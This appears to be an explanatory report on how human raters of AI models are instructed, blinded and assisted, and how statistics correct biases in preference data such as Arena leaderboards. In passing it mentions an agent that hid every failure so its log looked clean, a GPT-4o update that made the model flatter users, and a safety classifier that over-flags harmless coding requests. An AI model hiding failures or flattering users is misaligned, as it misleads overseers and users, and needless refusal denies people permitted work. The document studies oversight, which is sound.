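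### How instructions direct attention

If a company asks raters only about tone, they have little reason to check dates, and the form may have no place to report a wrong one. Without a specific question, people may notice only that something is slightly off, as GPT-4o's expert testers did.

For InstructGPT, published in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. In the evaluation, labelers could still prefer a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the stakes were high, as in medical or legal advice.

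Suppose one answer solves the user's whole problem but includes a false claim, and another is accurate but incomplete. A careful labeler might choose the first for the training data and the second in the evaluation. The labeler would look inconsistent if only the choices were recorded, so anyone who reuses the data also needs the instructions. The error-checking experiment by Hosking and colleagues also suggests that instructions can change ratings.

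OpenAI later published its *Model Spec* (2024), which sets out how its models should behave, and intended labelers to use it as a guideline for RLHF. Parts of the first draft came from documents that OpenAI had already used for RLHF, but it had not yet used the draft itself, so the draft is only partial evidence of what raters had read by then.

In December 2024, Google reportedly changed how GlobalLogic raters should handle questions outside their expertise. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relays a TechCrunch report based on internal guidance. Raters could previously skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. The new guidance read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were instead to judge the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked the knowledge.

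A Google spokesperson replied that the change wouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters can comment on things like formatting without knowing the subject. That is true if Google keeps those ratings separate from judgments of correctness, but not if it combines them into one overall preference. Suppose 100 raters compare medical answer A, which is correct, with answer B, which is wrong but better presented. The 20 raters with medical training choose A 90% of the time, and the other 80 choose it 30% of the time. A gets 90% of the votes if those 80 skip the task, but only 42% if everyone votes. Google could restore the 90% result by setting aside votes that come with a note about missing expertise, provided raters recognise what they don't know. In its statement to Engadget, Google didn't mention what it does with the notes.

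The company said the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but together help it measure how well its systems work. Yet Ricardo Levario, a former teacher whom Fraizer interviewed, also rewrote answers and drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products. Both accounts can be true, because a company can use ratings for measurement and rewritten answers for training. But a rater who does both kinds of task may not know which could change a model.

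### Changing rules and short deadlines

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers in 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited through social media and worker networks, and the union has an interest in organising these workers. People with complaints may therefore have been more likely to respond, and the percentages may not apply to raters in general.

Half of the respondents said the standards for remaining in good standing were somewhat unclear, and another 36% called them very unclear. According to the report, 87% regularly received tasks without adequate training, but that figure includes 37% who said it happened "sometimes", which could mean once a month. For 46%, it happened several times a week or more.

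A fact-checker in Florida described instructions that went through three or four revisions in quick succession. A log therefore has to include the version of the guidelines in force as well as the version of the model. Unclear rules also give raters a reason to guess what answer the client wants. SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit that investigates multinational corporations, notes that some platforms pay for a task only if the client approves the work.

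Raters can't always ask a colleague, either. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic forbade content moderators from asking each other too many questions but expected 97% accuracy. GlobalLogic declined to comment, and Google said that Hitachi was responsible for its employees' working conditions.

Deadlines limit how much material raters can use, even when a company shows them all of it. One Telus worker said that raters might get five paid minutes to check a three-hour video, enough to watch less than 3% of it at normal speed. A former Outlier worker described essay-length tasks with a five-minute target. Dias found that people in Brazil who checked posts for Meta through the platform Appen had about 90 seconds for each one, and that some used ChatGPT for help.

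### Does secrecy have to cover the purpose?

Some of this secrecy protects trade secrets. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026), which summarizes further reporting by Cox's outlet, 404 Media, mentions projects with more than 10,000 contractors. In a group that large, someone may well leak the name of an unreleased model despite signing a confidentiality agreement. That risk is a good reason to withhold unannounced features and release dates, but a much weaker reason to hide that the ratings will help train a commercial chatbot, because that would tell competitors very little. Hiding the client isn't always necessary either, since Google's raters at GlobalLogic know whom they are working for.

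Preventing bias requires hiding which model wrote which answer. When the answers come from rival companies, it may also require hiding the client's name, because raters who know who is paying might try to identify that company's answer and favour it. If both answers come from the client's own models, knowing the client's name wouldn't lead raters to favour either one, though it could still raise or lower both scores.

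An AI company can usually tell raters the general purpose of their job. People in a blinded clinical trial know what the trial is for and which treatments it compares, but not which one they are getting. Similarly, a company could tell raters that it is comparing two versions of a tutoring program for children, which they need to know to judge whether an explanation is too difficult. It should not tell them which version it hopes will win, because they might try to give it the result it wants.

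Companies also fear manipulation by raters. IBTimes Australia quotes an OpenAI project rule for people who check other contractors' work: "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI." A rater who knows the warning signs can avoid them, so it makes sense to hide these signs and any test questions with known answers, but neither has to do with the client or the purpose of the job.

Knowing the purpose could still give some raters a motive for sabotage, but withholding it doesn't stop them from forming their own ideas about it. In the union survey, 52% of respondents believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs. One contractor who had trained models for several firms told 404 Media that they sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. Checks on the ratings can catch some of this, whatever the motive. The case for secrecy is strongest when a small group's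 votes will decide whether a model goes on sale, because each rater then has more influence.

### Can people agree to an unknown use?

Kauffman (2026), in *Done Data Work?*, recalls labelling satellite and aerial images through Amazon Mechanical Turk for a client called GeoHIVE. At first she marked cranes, whales and tortoises. Several years later, the task was to mark border crossings, and the examples showed footpaths and tyre tracks in a desert. The instructions gave neither the location nor the reason. She stopped after a few sets of images and discovered that GeoHIVE's owner, Maxar Intelligence, had contracts with the US Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. She doesn't know how her labels were used, but she would not knowingly have worked for either department.

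Kauffman objected to a possible use of the labels, and she couldn't have agreed to a use that nobody had described to her. Many people in other industries also don't know where their products end up. In one sense she had agreed to the job, because she could see the images and the pay and was free to stop. But stopping is harder for people who depend on the money, and a quarter of the respondents to the union survey relied on public assistance.

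In the same survey, 70% said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content, and 11% said they would lose their job if they refused. Rachael Sawyer, a GlobalLogic subcontractor who trained Google's AI to filter out violent and abusive material, refused to sign a waiver about the mental health risks. Fraizer reports that the company apparently let the matter go, but her working conditions stayed the same. Raters can consent to seeing disturbing material without knowing who the client is, as long as the form describes the material and refusing carries no penalty, but to consent to how their work will be used, they need at least a broad description of that use.

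Kauffman proposes letting workers opt out of projects that build or maintain weapons or surveillance systems. Platforms already match people to tasks by asking questions such as whether they own an iPhone, so they could also ask workers which uses they object to, without naming any client. The sociologist Milagros Miceli goes further, telling Dias that all workers should know who they are working for.

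An opt-out would protect people only if clients described their projects honestly and updated the description when the use changed. It also suits work on satellite images better than chatbot ratings, because the same chatbot can help a schoolchild and a soldier, and its developer may not know all its future customers when it collects the ratings. The developer might honestly be able to promise raters only a list of the uses it has planned and the ones it rules out.

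### Telling raters afterwards

Some information would bias a rating only if raters had it in advance. Psychologists who have to mislead participants during an experiment normally explain the deception in a debriefing afterwards, and may let people withdraw their data. Arena similarly shows the models' names after each vote. At the end of a project, a contractor could tell paid raters which models they had compared, who the client was and how it had used their ratings.

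Paid raters may judge the same models for months. If they learn the models' names after every task, they can start to recognise each model's style and form expectations about the next answer. Withholding the names until the project ends avoids this, but some raters will have left by then. The median respondent in the union survey had been with their current employer for only a year.

Debriefing raters after a job can't replace getting their consent beforehand. Someone who learns afterwards that the client was a military contractor can refuse the next job, but withdrawing the old ratings is difficult once the client has trained a model on them. A better compromise would be to describe the type of client and the planned uses before the work begins, and name the client afterwards. Raters who do disturbing work may also need a debriefing to talk about what they have seen. A subcontractor for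 GlobalLogic told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that there was never any debriefing after tasks involving suicide, mutilation and child abuse.

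## How do these gaps distort preference data, and what can statistics repair?

Once a company has collected its ratings, it usually can't go back and show the raters what they were missing, but it can adjust the ratings statistically. How well this works depends largely on whether the raters' errors cancel out or are mostly in the same direction.

### Random error and shared bias

Random errors, such as misread questions and wrong clicks, favour model A about as often as model B, so they cancel out as votes accumulate, but a bias that raters share does not.

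Suppose models A and B are equally good, but raters can see their names, and A's famous name adds 0.4 to its score in the Bradley–Terry formula. A then wins about 60% of the votes (σ(0.4) = 1/(1 + e^−0.4) ≈ 0.60). That is a lead of about 70 points (0.4 × 400/ln 10) on the Elo scale used in chess.

| Votes | A's share, with 95% interval | A's apparent lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 60% ± 5 | 70 ± 35 |
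| 10,000 | 60% ± 1 | 70 ± 7 |
| True value | 50% | 0 |

The margin of error for A's share is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/n) for n votes. This formula treats votes as repeated tosses of a weighted coin. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) simulates human feedback the same way. The margin covers only random error. After 24 votes, the standard error has fallen to 10 percentage points, the same size as the bias. Beyond that, bias makes up most of the error, and a narrower interval mainly makes the wrong answer look more certain.

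The bias can vary between raters. If A's name added 0.4 for half the raters and subtracted 0.4 for the rest, A would win 50% of the votes. That result could still be wrong for a new group of raters with a different mix of opinions about A.

### Why agreement can mislead

Companies often ask several people to rate the same answer and take the majority view. If five raters are each right 70% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. The gain disappears if they all make the same mistakes.

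For example, five raters check 100 summaries of web pages without seeing the pages. Twenty summaries are fluent but misreport the page, and every rater accepts all 100. The raters agree perfectly, but the majority verdict is wrong on those 20. If one rater then gets the pages and rejects the 20 bad summaries, average agreement between pairs of raters falls to 92%. A company that measured quality by agreement would conclude that its ratings had got worse. If it also dismissed the rater who disagreed most often, it would lose the only one who had seen the pages.

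### Measuring the effect of a name

A company can estimate how showing model names affects votes by randomly choosing which raters see them. If model A wins 50% of the blind votes and 60% of the named ones, showing the names raised its score by about 0.4 in log-odds. With 400 votes in each group, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.7. With 10,000 in each, it runs from about 0.35 to 0.46.

The blind votes are enough to compare A and B, so the correction is mainly useful for other votes cast with names shown, such as ratings from inside a product. Using it there assumes the name has the same effect, but label effects vary with what people judge. Blind votes may also reflect more than quality, since the EmoPrefer audit could predict many of them from the systems' identities alone.

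Arena collects named votes for research, in a mode where visitors choose two models and compare them side by side. Comparing these votes with the blind ones would not isolate the effect of the names, because visitors chose the models themselves. People who pick Claude may already like how it writes.

Arena does correct for a related bias. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since March 2026 it has turned 10% of direct chats, in which a visitor talks to a chosen model, into battles between two randomly selected models. When Arena began counting votes from these battles in May, it reported that they favoured the model on the left and models from the same organisation as the model used earlier in the conversation. It added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry formula to keep these advantages out of the models' scores.

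Arena selects the models at random, so it can measure the same-organisation advantage fairly well, but the term doesn't show what causes it. Visitors may be loyal to a company, or prefer a reply that matches the style of the conversation so far. The model may also be better at continuing a conversation that a related model began, which would be a real benefit to the user. The correction removes all of these effects from the score.

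### Adjusting for length and style

In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a similar correction for the look of an answer. They added four features to the formula: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, lists and bold elements. With length alone, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(q_A − q_B + γz), with z = (length of A − length of B)/(length of A + length of B).

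The coefficient γ measures how strongly length is associated with winning. Dividing the length difference by the combined length makes a 20-token difference count much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (z = 0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (z = 0.02).

Suppose γ is 0.6, and A's answers have 400 tokens while B's have 200, so z is 0.33. Length then adds 0.2 to A's advantage. If A wins 60% of the votes, its total advantage is 0.4, and the correction attributes half of that to length. A's lead falls from 70 rating points to 35, which corresponds to winning 55% of votes when the answers are equally long.

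Estimating γ requires battles in which the difference in length varies. If A's answers were always twice as long as B's, votes between the two could not show whether people liked the length or the model. Data from other models can help, but only if length has the same effect for them. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French voting site Compar:IA, estimates the effect of style after accounting for stable differences between models. It cautions that a model's remaining score "should not be read as pure skill".

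After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time in Arena's rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which uses the same method on a much smaller set of votes.

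Researchers have to estimate the effect of length separately for each setting. *RSI Arena* reports a length coefficient of 0.169 in one stage of its voting and 0.394 in the next, compared with 0.249 in Arena's 2024 data. The interval for the 0.169 estimate includes zero, so the 795 votes in that stage can't establish whether longer answers had an advantage. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, and it returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary formula while it studied why.

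*Polyrating* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) extended the approach to more features. It gives each model a base rating, adds adjustments for tasks such as coding, and estimates the effect of each bias across all models at once. It also starts from the assumption that the adjustments are probably small, which prevents a handful of votes from producing extreme values.

In a public sample of Arena votes, the difference in length between two answers accounted for 41 rating points on average. The top ten models on the leaderboard were only 50 points apart. Readability added 11 points and positive sentiment added 8, while formality subtracted 15. Position on the screen accounted for less than 3 points.

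### When style is part of quality

It is odd to call readability a bias, since most people prefer clear answers. An answer may also be longer because it warns about a dangerous drug interaction. If raters prefer it for that warning, correcting for length can reduce the model's credit for including it.

Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their analysis is observational, and they note that step-by-step reasoning, for example, can make an answer both longer and better. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, which adds an answer's emotional tone to the formula, has the same limitation because positive answers may also be better.

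*MedArena* (2026), a comparison of models by clinicians, counts the presence of citations as a style feature. Correcting for citations can remove something doctors are right to value, because a citation can let them check a claim about a dose. But a citation can also be mere decoration, especially if nobody opens it.

A style-controlled score estimates how often people would choose a model if the measured features were equal. Someone choosing a chatbot may care more about the answers as they appear, so it makes sense to publish the unadjusted score too, as *RSI Arena* does. An experiment could separate style from content more reliably. Researchers could write a short and a long version of one answer, with the same facts, and randomly assign raters to compare one or the other with the same rival answer. Li and colleagues said they planned randomised trials of length and formatting.

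### Weighting and removing votes

Arena also decides which votes to count and how much weight to give them. According to its changelog, it added a filter in September 2025 that removes votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns, because it considers those votes arbitrary. The filter helps if these voters are careless or dishonest, but it could make the data worse if some of them are experts who notice errors that everyone else misses, like the one rater who had the web pages.

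Arena also filters votes based on their conversations. It limits how many votes it keeps for the most common prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. It now uses a language model to find conversations that reveal a model's identity, and this filter flags less than 4% of votes. Both filters make the data cleaner, but they don't give the remaining voters any more evidence.

The same is true of weighting battles by how rarely they occur. Arena says this keeps scores unbiased however often the site chooses each model, but that claim covers only the bias from uneven pairings. If every voter accepts the same false statement, reweighting the battles doesn't reveal it. The weighting also makes the scores more variable, and Arena warned that wider intervals would lead to more ties.

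Giving more weight to better-informed raters can improve accuracy if the data can be used to identify them. In the earlier example of two medical answers, counting only the votes of raters with medical training would put the correct answer well ahead. If the error were in a patient record that none of them could see, their training might not help.

### Cases that look the same

Two answers can have identical wording and citations even though one model read the cited page and the other invented a claim that is false for its own page. If three raters who see neither page accept such answers 90%, 70% and 50% of the time, equal weights give each answer an average acceptance of 70%. Giving the strictest rater three times the weight lowers the average to 62% for both answers. No other weights could separate them either, because each rater responds to both in the same way.

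In training, even a perfect model of raters' beliefs may not reveal what they value, according to Lang and colleagues' ambiguity theorem. Dekoninck and colleagues note that if every model performs poorly at a task, preference data can show which one does relatively well, but not that all of them are bad at it. Votes on a released model also can't reveal the private scores of variants that the developer chose not to disclose.

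The company needs information from outside the ratings to tell the two answers apart. It may have a log showing which pages the models opened, even if the raters never saw it. It could also have experts check a random sample of 200 answers out of 10,000 that raters accepted. If the experts find 30 wrong, the company can estimate that 15% of the accepted answers are wrong, give or take 5 percentage points. This corrects the overall count, but the company still doesn't know which of the 9,800 unchecked answers are wrong.

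### Pooling votes for successive versions

Ratings can also mislead when a model changes but keeps the same name. Suppose version 1 wins 50% of its battles with a rival and version 2 wins 62%. With 6,000 votes for version 1 and 2,000 for version 2, the pooled win rate is 53%, with an interval of about one percentage point either way, which excludes the true win rate of both versions. The leaderboard would show a lead of 21 rating points over the rival, although version 2, the current one, leads by 85.

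*Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) points out that a score calculated from all the votes at once approaches the true score only if the true score is fixed. If two versions of a model share one name, the calculated score approaches a mixture of their scores that depends on how many votes each version received.

Elo, the rating method used in chess, adapts to change by updating the score after every game:

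new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result).

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If K is 16 and the two sides are evenly matched, a win adds 8 points. Recent results count most, so the rating gradually follows a model that improves, but it also depends on the order of the votes. Boubdir and colleagues shuffled the same 1,000 simulated results and found that a single ordering could rank two close models wrongly. Averaging over at least 100 orderings made the ratings much more stable. This works well for a model that stays the same, but if the model changed halfway through, shuffling mixes the votes from before and after the change.

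Polyrating gives each version its own rating but assumes that consecutive minor versions are probably similar. Suppose version 1 has a well-established rating of 1200, and the votes for version 2 alone give a rating of 1260 with a standard error of 20. If Polyrating assumes that updates change a rating by about 20 points (one standard deviation), it estimates 1230 for version 2. If more votes reduce the standard error to 5 and still give 1260, the estimate rises to about 1256.

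In a test on Arena data, this improved efficiency by 38% when 10,000 votes on later versions were available. Dekoninck and colleagues exclude major updates, such as the change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, because the old rating is weak evidence of how good the new model is. Someone therefore has to decide which updates are minor. An unchanged product name doesn't settle this, since OpenAI kept the name GPT-4o for an update that made the model flatter users.

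Laboratories have long trained models on combined ratings of successive versions. In 2022, Anthropic updated its models about once a week, using both new and existing ratings. Meta collected ratings for Llama 2 in weekly batches. It used its latest models to produce the answers to be rated, because a reward model becomes less accurate when answers stop resembling those it was trained on.

Pooling is less of a problem for a reward model than for a leaderboard, because a reward model scores individual answers, and an old answer doesn't change when a new version comes out. But what an answer implies about hidden work can change. In the installation example, a clean log was worth less once the agent hid every failure. A reward model trained on well-informed ratings of both versions, without version labels, would give the log a score between the right scores for the two versions, so it would be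 wrong for both.

Arena faced a change of this kind in 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, suspended access on 12 June because of US export controls, and restored it on 1 July, according to a notice reproduced by Willison (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a new classifier that blocks certain cybersecurity requests and sends them to another model, Opus 4.8. It also flags harmless coding requests more often than before. On 12 July, Arena recalculated Fable 5's scores on its code, vision, document and search leaderboards, using only votes from 1 July onwards. The changelog gives no reason, but the cutoff matches the date of the model's return. The changelog lists no similar change to the main text leaderboard.

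### What to record with each rating

An analyst can separate versions or conditions only if the data identify them. Arena now identifies some of them in the names on its leaderboard. When a new version of the image generator grok-imagine-image took over that name, Arena added a date to the older version's name. It lists copies of the Seedream image model separately when another company hosts them. Many entries also include the reasoning setting, as in "claude-opus-5.5-high".

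A model's safety filters also belong in the record. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* argues that test scores for Fable 5 describe a system that can change, because Anthropic can adjust its classifiers at any time. Human ratings of the model have the same problem.

| Record to keep | What it lets an analyst do |
|---|---|
| Exact version, host and time of the rating | Separate votes from before and after an update |
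| Settings, including the system prompt, tools, reasoning level and safety filters | Check whether the rated configuration matches the one people use |
| Both outputs and everything else the rater saw, including names, sources, earlier messages and screen position | Measure the effects of names, style and position, and identify ratings made without key evidence |
| Time allowed and time taken | Find ratings made too quickly for the rater to have read the material |
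| Version of the instructions | Avoid mixing ratings that put helpfulness first with ratings that put truthfulness first |
| A scrambled rater ID, relevant expertise and how the rater got the task | Weight informed raters, and distinguish random assignment from a rater's own choice |

The rating software already has most of this information, so storing it should take little extra work. The exact model version is harder to record when the model runs on another company's computers, because the platform may have only the model name it requested. In that case, the time of each vote is especially useful. Arena could drop Fable 5's early votes because it had recorded when people cast them, whereas if it had kept only the totals, it would have had to start counting again.

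## How do laboratories decide what to hide from raters and what to show them?

Ideally, a laboratory hides whatever identifies the model and shows whatever helps raters check the work. These aims can conflict, because a model's style reveals which model it is but is also part of the answer. Checking also takes time, which is expensive when the raters are experts. The laboratory has to make most of these choices before rating begins, because raters who have already seen the models' names can't vote blind.

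OpenAI and Microsoft have published accounts of how they decided what to show raters and what to hide. Neither company varied what its raters saw, so the evidence on which choices improve ratings comes mostly from separate experiments.

### GDPval: experts with the source files

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI tests models on professional work. They asked experienced people in 44 occupations to write tasks based on their own jobs. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files such as spreadsheets or drawings, and the professional's own finished work. Models then did the same tasks.

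The researchers hired more experts from the same occupations to grade work on the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public. Each grader received the request and the reference files, ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and wrote a detailed justification. The researchers sampled each model three times per task and had three people grade each sample, which gave 1,980 comparisons per model with the human professional's work.

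Graders took over an hour on average to make a comparison, and an average of 109 minutes when the task was new to them. A professional needed 404 minutes to do the task from scratch. If graders judged one model at a time, a full set of comparisons would therefore take about 2,000 hours or more, roughly a year of full-time work for one person.

These graders had the expertise, source material and time that raters in many other studies lacked. An accountant could trace a figure in a report back to the spreadsheet, for example. But the paper doesn't mention giving graders a log of what the model did, so they may have had trouble checking claims that didn't come from the reference files.

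The blinding was incomplete because the researchers removed model names from filenames but left the style and content alone. They warn that graders may have recognised some models, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Graders may also have recognised which work came from a person. If they marked down work they thought an AI had produced, as readers did in the Queneau experiment, the models' win rates would be too low. The researchers don't report testing whether graders could guess the source, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

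Patwardhan and colleagues report that experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. They score a vote for the model as 1, a vote for the human as 0 and a tie as 0.5, and calculate

agreement = 1 − |first grader's score − second grader's score|.

Two graders who pick opposite winners score 0, and if one picks a winner while the other calls a tie, they score 0.5. The average agreement score depends partly on how evenly matched the competitors are. GPT-4o's work beat the human's 12.5% of the time. Leaving ties aside, two graders who each independently picked GPT-4o at that rate would agree 0.125² + 0.875² = 78% of the time. For GPT-5, which won 39% of the time, they would agree 52% of the time. Consistent with this, the researchers found the highest agreement for the weakest models. An average across models therefore doesn't show how well experts agree about work of similar quality.

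Other experts later re-examined tasks that GPT-5 had lost. They judged GPT-5's work to be better in 23% of their ratings and bad or catastrophic in about 29%. This second check was apparently not blind. One answer option listed in the paper was to disagree with the original grader because the model's work was better, which would have told the experts both which work was the model's and how it had first been graded. Some might have disagreed more often without that information.

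### Microsoft's comparisons for MAI-Thinking-1

*MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on its reasoning model of the same name, compares the model with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 1,276 tasks in English, 30% of them with more than one turn. Experts wrote some of the prompts, and others came from the logs of Copilot, Microsoft's consumer chatbot. The contractor Surge AI supplied the raters, who had passed tests of skills such as fact-checking and reading comprehension.

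Raters first assessed each answer separately for instruction following, factuality, conciseness and relevance, completeness, and style and tone. They recorded no issues, minor issues or major issues for each quality, and could use a search engine to check facts. They then chose between the two answers on a seven-point scale from −1.5 to 1.5. The error-checking experiment by Hosking and colleagues supports this order.

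MAI-Thinking-1 won 49% of its comparisons with Sonnet, tied 6% and lost 45%. Its average preference score was 0.07, with a margin of error of 0.06. That lead is about a seventh of the 0.5 gap between points on the scale. Against Opus it won 43%, tied 5% and lost 52%. Microsoft AI's launch post, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, reports that users preferred the model to Sonnet, while another Microsoft page describes the two as "at parity". The data fit either description, because the lead over Sonnet is barely larger than the margin of error.

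MAI-Thinking-1's advantage over Sonnet came from conciseness (0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1) and style (0.08), with no clear difference in factuality (−0.02, with a margin of 0.02). Raters can't have been rewarding style alone, because they also rated MAI-Thinking-1 above Opus for conciseness and style but preferred Opus overall. MAI-Thinking-1's small deficits in instruction following and factuality may have mattered more to them, or Opus may have had strengths that none of the five categories covered.

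Microsoft removed Copilot prompts that lacked necessary context or required tools such as a coding environment. This makes the ratings more reliable, but they provide little evidence of how the models compare on the work that raters find hardest to check.

### What the published accounts leave out

The launch post and Surge, which sells human evaluations, both say the comparison was blind, but the human evaluation section of Microsoft's report doesn't. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, points out that nobody has independently verified the result.

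| Detail | GDPval | *MAI-Thinking-1* report |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden names | Yes, with a warning about recognisable styles | Not stated, though the launch post calls the comparison blind |
| Model versions and settings | Model names, plus some tools and settings | Model names only, for the human comparison |
| What raters saw | The request, reference files and unlabelled work | The prompt and both answers, with a search engine for facts |
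| Time per comparison | Over an hour on average | Not stated |
| Agreement between raters | 71%, with the formula | "Strong", with no figure |
| Whether raters could identify the models | Not tested, as far as the paper reports | Not stated |

A model's settings can matter as much as its name. Patwardhan and colleagues used Claude through its own app so it could create files, and gave OpenAI's models web search and a tool for running code. Claude did especially well on formatting and slide layout, so someone who uses the same model without the app's file tools might get worse results. Microsoft's report states that Sonnet ran at maximum reasoning effort on some automated tests, but doesn't say whether it did for the human raters. Neither account gives the dated version of each competing model.

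### Critiques written by AI

Giving raters a search engine or a way to run code helps only if they know what to check. Laboratories have therefore tried using AI to point out possible errors. In an early example, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise short summaries that focused on one aspect of a text (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Labelers who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone. They were also 50% more likely to find the intended flaw in summaries that people had written to mislead.

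Most of the flaws that assisted labelers reported came directly from the model's critiques, so the critiques helped only if labelers could tell good ones from bad ones. Finding more flaws also doesn't guarantee better overall ratings, because a labeler may give too much weight to a trivial flaw.

OpenAI's next version was CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reviews code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and describe them, so that the researchers had known errors to test reviewers with. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per program. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers missed bugs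 mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know the software libraries used.

Contractors also compared critiques without being told whether a person or a model had written them. For errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, they preferred the model's critique to the human one 63% of the time. The researchers did show raters a description of the known bug, and found that raters agreed more when they had it.

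Blinding was harder when the researchers were collecting training data, because contractors had to rank several AI critiques alongside one based on their own description of the bug. They usually rated their own critique higher than independent raters did. In the final evaluation, McAleese and colleagues made sure that nobody rated their own critique.

CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as "flawless", mostly in tasks that didn't involve code. But it sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

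### When the assistant is wrong

An AI assistant that helps raters can mislead them in much the same way as the answer they are rating. In Community Notes, users of the social network X write and rate fact-checks. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) suggests giving the raters AI aids but acknowledges that these aids could make the same mistakes as an AI that writes the notes.

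In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much of an AI assistant's work raters should see. Their assistant searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and judged whether a sentence from one of Gemini's answers was accurate. They focused on 280 sentences about which the assistant was unsure. People working alone judged 69.3% of these correctly, compared with about 60% for the assistant.

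Separate groups then saw different parts of the AI's work. Showing raters search results and selected quotations, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict, raised their accuracy to 73.3%. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did not fall when it was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without help).

Adding the reasoning and the verdict helped more when the AI was right, raising accuracy to 86%. But when the AI was wrong, it made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters, so there was no clear gain overall. Search results alone made no measurable difference, perhaps because raters could already search for themselves.

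The 4-point gain from evidence may be due to chance. The researchers tested nine kinds of assistance, and even if none worked, there would be roughly a 19% chance that at least one would produce a result this extreme. The gain disappeared in a later round, after the raters had become more skilled. By then, showing them the full output with the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone. A laboratory therefore can't test an aid once and assume it will keep helping.

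*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in a larger study, with 416 raters and 3,957 questions on topics such as factual accuracy, deception and unsafe plans. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about.

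| Raters' accuracy (majority of three) | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's candidates: all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Sonnet's candidates: questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini's smaller questions: all questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Gemini's smaller questions: questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, because raters did better on questions the AI got right and worse on questions it got wrong. The questions it got wrong matter most for oversight, since a rater who repeats the AI's mistakes can't correct them. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups of raters could explain part of the change.

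To keep raters from simply following the AI, the researchers put Sonnet's candidate answers in random order and hid how confident it was. Even so, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another candidate was right, raters chose the right one only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another. Perhaps the top answer came with the most convincing rationale. Gemini's method was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on one set of questions it filled in 96% of the answers itself.

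Using another company's model as the assistant may not solve this. Sonnet's and Gemini's errors were more closely correlated with each other (0.60) than with people's errors (0.41). An unaided person is therefore more likely than a second model to catch what the first model missed.

AI critiques may also make raters agree for the wrong reason, since people who all read the same critique could easily converge on the view it presents. In a small feasibility study, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper based on an AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper and four raters are too few to establish that the critique caused the closer agreement.

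Some tools help raters find problems without giving them a verdict. *ExCritique* (2026) visualizes AI-generated explanations and automated quality scores so that people can look for problems in both. Participants found more problematic examples with it than with a simpler tool, even in a short session.

### Two-stage rating

A laboratory can also collect judgments both before and after raters see information that might help or bias them. In two-stage rating, the rater first judges the outputs without names or extra evidence, and the software locks that judgment. The software then shows the withheld information, records a second judgment, and keeps both.

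Suppose a laboratory includes 200 answers it knows are wrong. Without the sources, raters accept 120 of them, a false positive rate of 60%. After reading the sources, they reject 70 of those 120 but accept 5 they had rejected before. They now accept 55 of the 200, so the rate falls to 27.5%. If the laboratory had kept only the final verdicts, it could not tell that raters corrected 70 mistakes and made 5 new ones after reading the sources.

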